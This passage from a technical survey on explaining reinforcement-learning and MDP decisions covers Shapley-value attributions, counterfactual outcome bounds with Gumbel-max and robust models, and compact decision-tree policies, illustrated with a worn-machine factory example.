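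The formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change in the result.
- **Symmetry:** players who always contribute the same amount receive the same share.
- **Nullity:** a player who never changes the result receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, so are the shares.

To explain a decision, researchers treat the features of the state as the players. They then have to define v by deciding what the result is and what happens when some features are unknown.

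### The action, the return and the prediction

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL, extends their 2023 conference paper. It separates three results that earlier work often confused:

- **Behaviour:** the probability of choosing the action. If some features are unknown, SVERL averages this probability over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- **Outcome:** the expected return the agent actually obtains. SVERL assumes that the agent acts on the known features whenever it is in the state being explained, and on all the features everywhere else.
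- **Prediction:** an estimate of the expected return. SVERL averages the estimates for the states that match the known features, without changing what the agent does.

In one example, a self-driving car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows both signs. Each turn has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination has a reward of 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length.

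At the first junction, the shares are:

| Result to explain | No features known | Both features known | Direction's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign makes the car more likely to turn right, but this doesn't affect the return because both routes are equally long. The sign lowers the predicted return because it reveals that the car is at the first junction, where the destination is further away. All three answers are correct, but mistaking one for another would lead to the wrong conclusion.

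Beechey and colleagues argue that this mistake is a risk in several earlier studies, which applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates. Their counterexample is a game of noughts and crosses between perfect players, which always ends in a draw. The agent has to block its opponent's line or lose. Every square has a share of zero in the prediction, because the predicted result is always a draw. The opponent's two marks have the largest shares in the return obtained, because the agent needs to see them to block.

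### Making larger problems feasible

An exact SVERL explanation requires a result for every subset of features, and each result can involve an average over every state. Beechey and colleagues' Minesweeper example has 16 squares, which give 65,536 subsets of features, and about 175,000 states. That is near the limit of what they could compute exactly.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the shares instead. To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the action probabilities when some features are hidden. A second network learns to give each feature a share, so that the shares of any subset add up to the change in those probabilities when that subset goes from hidden to known and all other features stay hidden. The method, FastSVERL, then adjusts the shares so that together they equal the change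 from knowing no features to knowing all of them. Explaining the return obtained requires another network, which estimates the return for each combination of state and known features.

They tested the method on versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a small version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values, the mean squared error of each network fell below 0.01. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would be large compared with the shares of 0.25 in the road example. Errors in the first network also made the later ones less accurate.

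The number of training updates barely changed in much larger versions of the game:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

These figures show that training stabilizes with a manageable amount of computation, but not that the shares are right. Exact values are infeasible to compute at this size, and the second network is trained to explain the first one's approximations. In one position from the largest game, the unused rows of the board received almost no credit and the recent guesses received most of it. This is plausible, but it is a single example.

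A faster variant replaces the first network with a single randomly chosen state that matches the known features. In the small game, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both versions can recover the exact shares if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. They leave user studies to future work.

### How much the answer depends on the method

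A more serious problem in the road example is that SVERL gives the distance half the credit for the turn, even though the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. By the standard of faithfulness, this is an error. It arises because SVERL averages only over situations that the car actually meets. In those situations, 10 miles always appears with an arrow pointing right, so knowing the distance is as informative as knowing the direction.

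The alternative is to vary each feature independently, which gives the direction the full 0.5 and the distance nothing. But this requires asking what the car would do at a sign that points left and gives 10 miles, and no such sign exists. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real situations, because a policy's response to an impossible state may be meaningless. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so few features are truly ignored. They accept that the choice may depend on the user, who must understand the assumption to read the shares correctly.

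The definition of a cause matters as well. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of MeanRESP with a standard Shapley method on 60 states from each of four test environments. The updated definition requires that no subset of the contingency changes the action, while the original checks only the whole contingency. The table shows the average correlation between the scores:

| Comparison | Highway | Lunar Lander | Taxi | Blackjack |
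|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and updated definitions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Original definition and Shapley | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Updated definition and Shapley | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

In Lunar Lander and Taxi, the original definition agreed more closely with the Shapley method than with the updated definition. The lists of top features differed by roughly 10–20% on average. Some agreement is expected because the MeanRESP score for a single variable is a Shapley value that gives less weight to cases where more of the other variables have changed. Nashed and colleagues see no reason in principle to prefer one definition and treat the choice as a tradeoff. A user who sees only one list won't know that another reasonable definition would have produced a different list.

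Single-variable scores also hide how causes combine. Suppose the factory compares its actual prices (5 for a repair, 40 for a replacement) with two sets of alternatives, and divides the credit for choosing to repair:

| Alternative prices (repair, replacement) | Change repair price only | Change replacement price only | Change both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | Repair | Repair | Run | 0.5 and 0.5 |
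| 30 and 10 | Run | Run | Run | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With the first set, either actual price is enough to justify the repair, but with the second, both are needed. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, so a manager who saw only the shares couldn't tell whether changing one price would reverse the decision.

MeanRESP can distinguish the two cases. Each price has a basic responsibility of 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the algorithm can also score the pair as a set. Nashed and colleagues count this as an advantage over Shapley methods. But eight variables already form 255 possible sets, and the published running times cover only single variables.

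People can misread the shares even when the calculation is correct. Beechey and colleagues report that their own 2023 paper misinterpreted one example because they accidentally swapped two features' contributions and then focused on only some of the combinations behind each average. They warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. They also prove that each feature's shares average exactly zero over everything the agent does, for both behaviour and prediction, because the shares measure departures from the agent's average. Averaging the shares therefore won't summarise the agent's policy.

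MeanRESP has a different limit. It explains only why the planner chose an action. If a worn machine runs for another step without breaking, changing the planner's calculation can't explain that luck, because explaining it requires working out what else could have happened in that particular run.

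## Explaining an outcome by what another action would have done

After a factory runs a worn machine for one more step and the machine breaks, someone may ask whether it would have survived at half speed. People usually ask this kind of question about a past run to learn from it or to assign blame. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where proving fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the lapse in care.

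An MDP can't answer this by itself. Its transition probabilities forecast what happens to worn machines in general, but the factory's operators also know that this one broke at full speed. It may have had a crack that would have broken it at any speed.

### One breakdown and two speeds

Suppose a worn machine breaks in the next step with probability 0.5 at full speed and 0.3 at half speed. A structural causal model of the machine determines its next state from its present state, the action and a noise term, which represents cracks, dust and anything else that decides the result in a particular step. The causal models in the previous section mostly described the planner's calculation rather than the machine.

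With two speeds and two possible results, the noise can put the machine in only four situations:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Breaks at both speeds | x |
| Breaks only at full speed | 0.5 − x |
| Breaks only at half speed | 0.3 − x |
| Survives at both speeds | 0.2 + x |

The first two rows add up to 0.5 and the first and third add up to 0.3, so the table agrees with the MDP whatever x is. The only restriction is that x must lie between 0 and 0.3, because no probability can be negative.

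Answering the question takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. The machine broke at full speed, so it was in one of the first two situations. Dividing their probabilities by 0.5 gives 2x for the first and 1 − 2x for the second.
2. Change the action to half speed and keep the noise as inferred.
3. Recompute the result. The machine survives only in the second situation, so the answer is 1 − 2x.

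This can be any number from 0.4 to 1, depending on how breakdowns work:

| x | How breakdowns work | Chance of surviving at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Half speed is simply gentler, so it never breaks a machine that full speed would spare | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | Breakdowns at the two speeds are unrelated | 0.7 |
| 0 | Each speed brings out a different fault, and no machine has both | 1 |

Someone who answers with the MDP's own figure of 0.7 has assumed the middle row, perhaps without realising it. More testing can measure the 0.5 and the 0.3 more precisely, but it can't show which row is right, because nobody can put the same machine through the same step at both speeds. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

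Some questions about the run still have clear answers. Repairing always leads to a good machine, so it would certainly have prevented the breakdown, whatever the noise. Half speed would also have been better on average, assuming a step at half speed earns 5 instead of 10. With the state values from earlier, the actual run was worth 10 + 0.9 × 29.41 = 36.47. Half speed would have been worth between 44.07 and 62.97, depending on the causal model, so it would have been better under every model.

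### The usual choice of causal model

Most researchers avoid the ambiguity by picking one causal model. Oberst and Sontag introduced the most popular one, after showing how much the choice can matter. In their example, an action can lead to four outcomes, and outcome 2 occurs. Two causal models fit the same probabilities and differ only in the order they list the outcomes. One model predicts with certainty that a different action would have led to outcome 3, and the other predicts outcome 4 with equal certainty.

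The first prediction looks wrong, because the new action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. It allows the result to switch from the observed outcome to another only if the new action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

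Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It scores each possible next state by adding a random number from the lopsided, bell-like Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the state's probability. The state with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, the method keeps random numbers consistent with the observed result, replaces the probabilities with those of the other action, and compares the scores again.

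At full speed, breaking and surviving are equally likely, so the machine breaks whenever the random number for breaking is the larger one. At half speed, surviving has an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the machine breaks only if the number for breaking is larger by more than that. Every breakdown at half speed would therefore also have been a breakdown at full speed. This is the case in the first row of the table above, and the model gives a survival chance of exactly 0.4.

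Oberst and Sontag used the model to debug a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients, hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a policy on the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, though it was worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic on average, but they could be matched to individual patients. In about 10% of cases, the model predicted that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one such patient, the prediction was wrong, but it led reviewers to check the record, which showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

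The Gumbel-max model can also give odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a system that moved to state 1 when it could have moved to state 0 or state 2, each with probability 0.3. This move is no evidence about whether state 0 or state 2 is more likely from a different starting state. Yet for the case where the system had started in state 1, the Gumbel-max model changes the MDP's probabilities for states 0 and 2 from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.65.

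### Changing several actions in a longer run

A longer run requires the same three steps at every time step. The result is a counterfactual MDP with the same states, actions and rewards as the original, but with separate transition probabilities for each time step, adjusted for what happened at that time step. Repeating the observed action in the observed state always gives the observed result. A planner can then search this MDP for better actions in the usual way.

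*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses it to find the best alternative that changes at most k of the observed actions. The algorithm adds to each state a count of the changes made so far, then works backwards from the last step. The limit keeps the explanation short and close to what the decision maker did.

They applied it to the therapy records of 73 people with depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 themes for a weekly session. With three changes allowed, the expected improvement was modest for most patients, but it exceeded 3% for a fifth and was 9.5% for one. That patient's alternatives mostly replaced sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting around when the depression got worse. A clinical psychologist who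 had worked on the original trial found this sensible.

Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small improvements as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. That conclusion relies on the Gumbel-max model, and they acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends heavily on it. The conclusion also relies on transition probabilities estimated from 73 patients with up to 20 sessions each, which is an average of fewer than 27 sessions for each combination of severity and theme.

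### Bounds that cover every causal model

Lally and colleagues compute the lowest and highest answers possible under any compatible causal model, instead of choosing one model. A direct search is feasible only for tiny problems. Even a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has about 10^77 noise values, one for each way of assigning a next square to every combination of square and move. They prove that the search reduces to short formulas that need only the probabilities for the observed action and the alternative.

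For the half-speed question, the formulas give the same range as the table of four situations, 0.4 to 1. Such ranges are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first, counterfactual stability, makes no difference here because their version applies only to the observed event, a breakdown at full speed, and switching to half speed makes survival more likely.

Oberst and Sontag's version is stronger because it covers every event that could have been observed, including a breakdown at half speed. Switching from half speed to full speed makes breaking more likely, so a machine that breaks at half speed must also break at full speed. That sets x to 0.3 and the answer to exactly 0.4.

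The second assumption is counterfactual monotonicity. It means that an observed outcome can't become less likely in the counterfactual world than the MDP makes it, and that an outcome which was possible but didn't occur can't become more likely. Breaking at half speed must then have a probability of at least 0.3, so the chance of survival is at most 0.7:

| Assumptions | Chance of surviving at half speed |
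|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 1 |
| Stability for the observed event | 0.4 to 1 |
| Stability for the observed event, and monotonicity | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.4 |

These ranges depend on 0.5 and 0.3 being exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities estimated from data, each known only to lie within an interval. Suppose the factory has tested about 400 machines at each speed and knows both breakdown probabilities to within 0.05. With both assumptions, the range then widens from 0.4–0.7 to 0.22–0.75. If the assumptions hold and the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true answers with at least 90% confidence.

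Lally and colleagues then look for the fewest changes to the actions that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen target, even under the least favourable model within the bounds. They can explain a success in the same way, by looking for the fewest changes that would have brought the reward below the target.

In one test, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid towards a goal and has to avoid a fire in the middle. On one observed path, it ended in the fire. Changing only its second action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have got it to the goal more than 60% of the time. The number of mistakes in a run therefore depends on the outcome the person has in mind.

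The other tests were a frozen lake with holes, the sepsis simulation and one aircraft avoiding another. The table shows the average worst-case reward over 100 observed paths, using probabilities estimated from 100,000 simulated paths. The table omits the sepsis simulation because the Gumbel-max method took too long to run on it.

| Environment | Robust method | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, moves go as intended 90% of the time | 283 | 227 |
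| Grid, moves go as intended 40% of the time | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen lake | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −24.6 | −78.3 |

The robust method's lead is unsurprising because it was designed to maximise this worst-case reward. The results show how much reward could be lost by relying on the Gumbel-max model if it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many actions would have to change. An accident investigator using it could therefore blame a single decision when changing that decision would not reliably have prevented the accident.

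### When the answer stops being useful

Uncertainty accumulates over a run. Suppose three worn machines all broke at full speed. The chance that all three would have survived at half speed is between 0.4³ = 0.064 and 1³ = 1. Monotonicity lowers the upper limit to 0.343, which is still more than five times the lower limit.

The grid experiments show the same problem. Lally and colleagues calculated bounds on what the best policy would have earned in each observed run, then averaged them over 100 runs:

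| Moves go as intended | True average | Bounds, exact probabilities | Bounds, 1,000,000 paths | Bounds, 10,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 333 | 249 to 387 | 241 to 389 | 183 to 398 |
| 40% | −40.1 | −192 to 102 | −221 to 119 | −284 to 144 |

In the less predictable grid, the bounds don't show whether the reward would have been positive or negative. More data can narrow them only to the values in the third column, because the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model.

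The causal ambiguity cancels out over many runs, so the true average is a single number. In the half-speed example, if x is 0.3, machines that broke at full speed would have survived at half speed with probability 0.4, and machines that survived at full speed would certainly have survived at half speed too. If x is 0, those probabilities are 1 and 0.4. The average is 0.7 in both cases. A factory choosing a speed for tomorrow therefore needs only the MDP. For the same reason, a causal model that gets the average right may still be wrong about individual cases. In the 2025 experiments, Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-max model also came close to the true average.

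Wide bounds can also lead to misleading advice. In the less predictable grid, the robust policy sometimes repeated the observed actions because the bounds were too wide to guarantee that any change would help. A reader could easily mistake the repetition for evidence that nothing would have helped.

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025) identify a less visible problem with the Gumbel-max model in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. As the counterfactual run moves away from the observed one, the observations may stop influencing it. In the machine example, this happens after one step. The factory replaced the broken machine, and replacement always works, so that step contains no information about how a worn machine would have fared. If the machine had survived at half speed, its chance of breaking in the following step would be the MDP's ordinary probability, and the rest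 of the counterfactual run would be a general forecast that looks like a finding about this machine.

Kazemi and colleagues address this problem by restricting the alternatives to those that the observed run still influences. This restriction can rule out the best policy, but in their experiments they still found optimal or nearly optimal policies.

Assumptions about the noise have no comparable remedy, because no data can test them. Monotonicity looks reasonable for most machines, but it is false if the machines that break at full speed are less likely than average to break at half speed. This could happen if tight bearings overheat at full speed, while loose ones vibrate badly only at half speed. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't apply. It may be most useful to ask the expert a physical question, such as "Could half speed ever break a machine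 that full speed would have spared?" If the expert confidently says no, then x is 0.3 and the chance of survival is 0.4, and the Gumbel distribution isn't needed.

### Changing the policy instead of the past

People asking for an explanation often want to know what to do differently, not what happened in one particular run. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach et al., 2025) starts with a policy that leads to a bad outcome too often and looks for the smallest change to the policy that brings the probability of that outcome below a chosen limit.

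Suppose the factory always runs worn machines at full speed, and its manager wants the chance of a breakdown in the next step to be at most 0.4. If the manager chooses half speed with probability q, the chance of a breakdown is 0.5 − 0.2q. The smallest change that meets this limit is to use half speed half the time. This calculation needs only the transition probabilities, so every causal model with those probabilities gives the same answer.

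Larger problems are harder because a change in one state affects how often the system reaches the others. Kobialka and colleagues treat the search as a nonlinear optimisation problem and have solved it for models with thousands of states. They can also produce several different alternatives, which helps when the smallest change is impractical. None of these shows whether the machine that broke would have kept working, so they are more useful for improving a policy than for settling a dispute about an accident.

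Researchers also use "counterfactual" for explanations that change something other than the action, such as the state. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, look for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. In their bike-sharing simulation, this might be a slightly different distribution of bikes that would have led the agent to restock another station. This kind of explanation covers why the agent chose its action but not what resulted from it.

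Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, change the planning problem itself, which is useful when no plan succeeds. In their example, which has no random events, a driver at a coffee shop has to make deliveries with a truck parked at a depot, but cannot get there. No choice of actions would help, so the explanation is that the driver would have to start at the depot.

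## Writing a whole policy as a readable decision tree

Most of the explanations so far cover one action or one run, but a plant manager who has to approve a policy needs to understand all of it. A table with one row per state becomes too long to read when there are many states. A decision tree can be much shorter, because one branch can cover thousands of states that share an action.

### From a table to a tree

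Suppose the factory tracks two variables, the machine's wear (from 0 to 4) and whether a spare part is in stock, which makes ten states. The policy is to repair the machine if its wear is 3 or 4 and a part is in stock, and to run it in the other eight states.

To turn this table into a tree, *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the state variables as features and the actions as labels, as in any other classification problem. The tree grows from the top:

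1. If all the states in a group have the same action, make a leaf with that action and stop.
2. Otherwise, try each available test and choose the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed.
3. Split the states by that test and repeat from step 1 for each group.

Entropy is the usual measure of how mixed a group is. It is 0 if all the group's states have the same action and 1 if they split evenly between two actions. Testing whether wear is at least 3 gives six states where the action is always to run and four that split evenly, so the weighted average entropy is 0.4. Testing for a spare part gives 0.49, so the wear test goes first because its average is lower. Testing for the part then separates the four mixed states by action. The resulting tree has five nodes (two tests and three leaves) and replaces a ten-row table.

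This procedure picks the best next test rather than searching for the smallest tree, so its trees can be larger than necessary. Most tools use similar shortcuts because finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case.

A tree's size also depends on which policy it has to represent. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a maze whose moves go wrong 10% of the time. The only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4, or up to four tests in a row. If an average of 13.3 steps is acceptable, a depth of 2 is enough, because the simpler policy steers the robot around a staircase in one corner rather than specifying good moves inside it.

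Their tool, dtPaynt, therefore searches for the best policy that fits a tree of a given depth, instead of starting with a fixed policy. This can produce a smaller tree without any loss of value. In one experiment, an optimal policy fitted a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy from a standard solver didn't fit one of depth 5.

### How dtControl 2+ε shrinks the tree

The user gives *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) a model and an allowed loss in value, ε. The tool returns a tree whose policy has a value within ε of the best possible from the starting state.

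The method begins by keeping several optimal actions for each state, which gives it more ways to find a short tree. Suppose two side-by-side rooms are connected by a door. The left room has an exit on its left, and the right room has one on its right. A policy that always takes the nearest exit requires three nodes, but "always go right" also gets everyone out and requires only one.

The tool keeps only optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the goal closer. Otherwise, the policy could repeat optimal actions without ever reaching the goal. For example, going through the connecting door is optimal in both rooms, because the exits are still available afterwards, but an agent that always does so never leaves. Where all actions are equally good, the tool also allows a random choice between them.

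It then drops the states whose action doesn't matter:

- states that the system can't reach from the start under any of the remaining policies
- states in which every action is acceptable, including those with only one action
- states that always lead to the same later state, whatever the system does on the way
- states from which the best and worst possible policies differ by less than ε

In the original three-state machine, "Broken" would be removed both because it offers only one action and because a machine that starts out good never breaks under the optimal policy. In the experiments, less than 1% of a model's states typically remained. Kinská and colleagues prove that any policy that agrees with the remaining rows loses at most ε.

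Other shortcuts can lower the policy's value. The tool can stop splitting a group when most of its states have the same action, and it can merge pairs of leaves in trees of fewer than 50 nodes. It then checks the finished tree with Storm, a program that computes the value of the tree's policy in the original model. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool uses the shortcuts less aggressively and rebuilds the tree. This check requires a model. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović and Schilling, 2025) presents a way to search for small trees without one, but it works only in environments with no randomness.

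Kinská and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot on a hillside. The robot must reach a place that needs repair without hitting obstacles, and it slides south 10% of the time.

| Tree for the robot | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Exact policy, from the older tool dtControl 2 | 33 |
| After safe reductions, still optimal | 21 |
| With an allowed loss of 0.001 | 5 |

The last tree amounts to "go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down". It is easy to remember but not quite optimal, because in some places the robot goes up when it should go right and so risks repeatedly sliding down into an obstacle. This reduces its chance of reaching the goal safely by at most one in a thousand.

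### Comparison on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues compared their tool with three others on 38 models, most with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. Their tool's direct predecessor is dtControl 2, described in *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021). The strongest competitor was dtNESt, from *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025). dtNESt builds a tree with dtControl 2 and then uses dtPaynt to look for smaller replacements for its branches.

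| Competitor | Its approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| dtControl 2 | Represents a given policy exactly | The new trees were always smaller, and over 100 times smaller on 12 benchmarks |
| dtPaynt | Searches for the best tree of limited depth | It solved only 15 benchmarks, and its trees were larger on 9 |
| dtNESt | Combines the other two | The new trees were at most half the size on 23 benchmarks, and over 10 times smaller on 10 |

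The new tool had some advantages. Kinská and colleagues took the smallest tree from 12 configurations, and their plots compare trees that could lose up to ε with exact trees from dtControl 2 and dtNESt. (dtControl 2 can't use an allowed loss, and dtNESt mostly crashed when given one.)

The comparison with dtControl 2 also depends on how much of the policy table it receives. For a protocol that stops several processes from using a resource at once, dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, while the new tool's tree had one. But in the dtPaynt experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues first removed unreachable states and those with only one action. The tree from dtControl 2 then had 1,258 tests, or about 2,500 nodes including the leaves, so most of the reduction came from removing those states.

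Kinská and colleagues consider a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. Their tool produced 15 such trees with ε = 0, 28 with ε = 0.000001 and 30 with ε = 0.01. Part of the increase from 15 to 28 is unrelated to simplification. With ε = 0, the tool failed on ten benchmarks because numerical errors had made the solver's supposedly optimal policy slightly suboptimal.

With ε = 0.01, one node was enough for 18 of the 38 benchmarks. A single-node tree prescribes the same action everywhere, with a random choice where that action isn't available. The dtPaynt experiments had already found optimal single-node trees for versions of two of the same protocols, although Kinská and colleagues describe the finding as previously unobserved.

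A decision tree with a single node can be the best explanation of a policy. In one benchmark, ten processes pass tokens around until only one token is left. This happens with probability 1 whatever order the processes act in, so the accurate explanation is that the order doesn't matter. The older tool's tree has 1,317 nodes and dtNESt's has 719, which makes arbitrary choices look important.

### What a nearly optimal tree leaves out

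The guarantee covers only the value from the starting state, and policies with nearly the same value can behave very differently. Take the version of the three-state machine in which a worn machine breaks with probability 0.12. If the allowed loss is 1 and the machine starts out good, a tree with the single leaf "run" is acceptable:

| Policy | Value from Good | Value from Worn | Expected breakdowns, starting from Good |
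|---|---|---|---|
| Repair when worn | 77.12 | 64.41 | 0 |
| Never repair | 76.14 | 62.89 | 0.48 |

The loss of 0.97 is only 1.3% of the value. But the optimal policy never lets the machine break, while the simpler one leads to about half a breakdown (discounted, as before). This would matter to a manager who worries about injuries that the model doesn't account for. The guarantee also doesn't cover a machine that is already worn, for which the loss is 1.52.

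The allowed loss is an absolute amount, so how much it matters depends on the problem. A loss of 0.01 is negligible if the expected cost is in the thousands. But if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.008, a policy that never succeeds is within 0.01 of the optimum. In such cases, the tool's pruning step returns a trivial tree. The node counts don't show whether any of the 18 single-node trees arose this way.

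Simplification can also remove the part that a reader most wants to see. In another benchmark, two stations share a communication line and have to deliver their messages as quickly as possible. Raising ε from 0.000001 to 0.01 shrinks the tree from five nodes to three and removes the branch for what to do after a collision. The expected time barely changes, but an engineer would probably ask about collisions first.

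The small tree describes the decisions exactly if the factory uses it to control the machine. If the original policy stays in control and the tree is only documentation, the tree is wrong wherever the two differ. The factory could avoid these errors by using the tree as its controller and accepting the small loss.

### When fewer nodes are harder to read

The tree for wear and spare parts has five nodes. If "parts" is 1 when there is a spare part and 0 otherwise, a single test can replace both of the others:

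wear + 2 × parts ≥ 5

The tree now has only three nodes, but most people would find it harder to read. Both dtControl 2 and its successor can use sums like this as tests. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of the tests as well as the number of nodes, but they measured only the number of nodes in their experiments and didn't ask any readers whether 15 was a sensible limit.

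Conversely, a simple rule can require an enormous tree. Suppose a policy depends on whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. If each test covers only one switch, every path must include tests for all 20, so the tree has 2^20 leaves, or more than a million. If "is the number odd?" is available as a test, the tree has three nodes. Tree size therefore depends on how well the available tests suit the policy, as well as on how complicated the policy is.

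Good tests usually have to come from someone who knows the system. Ashok and colleagues let experts supply their own tests and guide how the tree is built. The newer tool automatically takes its tests from the conditions in the model's description that determine when each action is possible. These tests are likely to be relevant, but they can still be obscure. The five-node tree for the communication line tests whether "s1 ≤ 1", which means that the first station is in its initial state or transmitting. Trees for policies with memory can be more obscure, because they may refer to memory states identified only by arbitrary numbers.

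A large tree can still be useful, since someone who asks about a single action only has to follow one path. But that path may include tests that weren't needed to justify the action, and finding a shorter reason takes more work.

### Policies that have no short description

Better tests and better tools can't always make a tree small. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) studies factored MDPs whose variables are all yes-or-no, and allows a policy to be any circuit that calculates an action from the state. A decision tree with simple tests can be rewritten as a circuit of similar size, so an MDP that no small circuit can solve can't be solved by a small tree of this kind either.

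He proves that some compactly described MDPs have no optimal policy of polynomial size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. That is, as these MDPs get larger, their optimal policies grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the description. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of problem classes, starting with P and NP, each apparently harder than the one before. If it collapsed, all the classes from some level up would be the same, which most researchers consider unlikely.

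The proof uses an MDP that works like a bet:

1. Chance writes a random logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false.
2. The agent bets that the formula is satisfiable (some combination of values makes it true) or unsatisfiable (none does).
3. Chance gives each variable a random value.

A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. For a formula with n variables, a bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) if the variables' random values make the formula true, and 1 if they don't. With three variables, there are eight combinations of values and the larger payout is 16. If exactly one combination makes the formula true, betting on "satisfiable" pays 16/8 + 7/8 = 2.875 on average, more than the 2 from betting on "unsatisfiable". If no combination makes it true, betting on "satisfiable" pays 1.

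An optimal policy therefore has to give the right answer for every formula. The same MDP covers all formulas with n variables, so a small optimal policy would be a small circuit that solves satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, for all of them. Earlier results show that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if such circuits existed for every n.

Liberatore's theorem is about exactly optimal policies. In his own example, a short policy would be enough if we allowed any practical amount of loss. With three variables, the random formula has 216 clauses that must all be true at once, so it is almost never satisfiable. An agent that always bets on "unsatisfiable" loses less than 10^-11 on average, and even less with more variables. Almost all the complexity of the optimal policy is in states that the agent is extremely unlikely to see.

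Liberatore leaves open whether a short policy can come close to the best one. Allender, Arora and colleagues show in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that sometimes it can't. They construct MDPs in which the policy has to play an all-knowing prover who answers a checker's random questions. Under a weaker assumption than Liberatore's, no policy of polynomial size comes within even a polynomial factor of the best expected reward. These MDPs are simple to write down, because each variable's next value depends on only a few others and the reward depends on just one.

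Both theorems rely on MDPs designed to contain a very hard problem, so neither shows that ordinary problems have long policies. Koller and Parr show in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000) that, under reasonable restrictions, the policies derived from a common type of approximate value function fit in a compact list of if-then rules. The small trees found for 30 of the 38 benchmarks also suggest that short, nearly optimal policies are common in practice. But a model that looks simple can have a complicated solution. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which a graph with at most three straight pieces describes the effect of each action, while the graph of the optimal policy has exponentially many pieces.

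When a whole policy would be too long to write down, a system can calculate the best action for its current state, take it, and repeat the calculation in the next state. Liberatore notes that each of these calculations can also be hard. With this approach, the plant manager has no complete policy to read and can only ask for explanations of individual actions.

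## Explaining what a hidden Markov model infers

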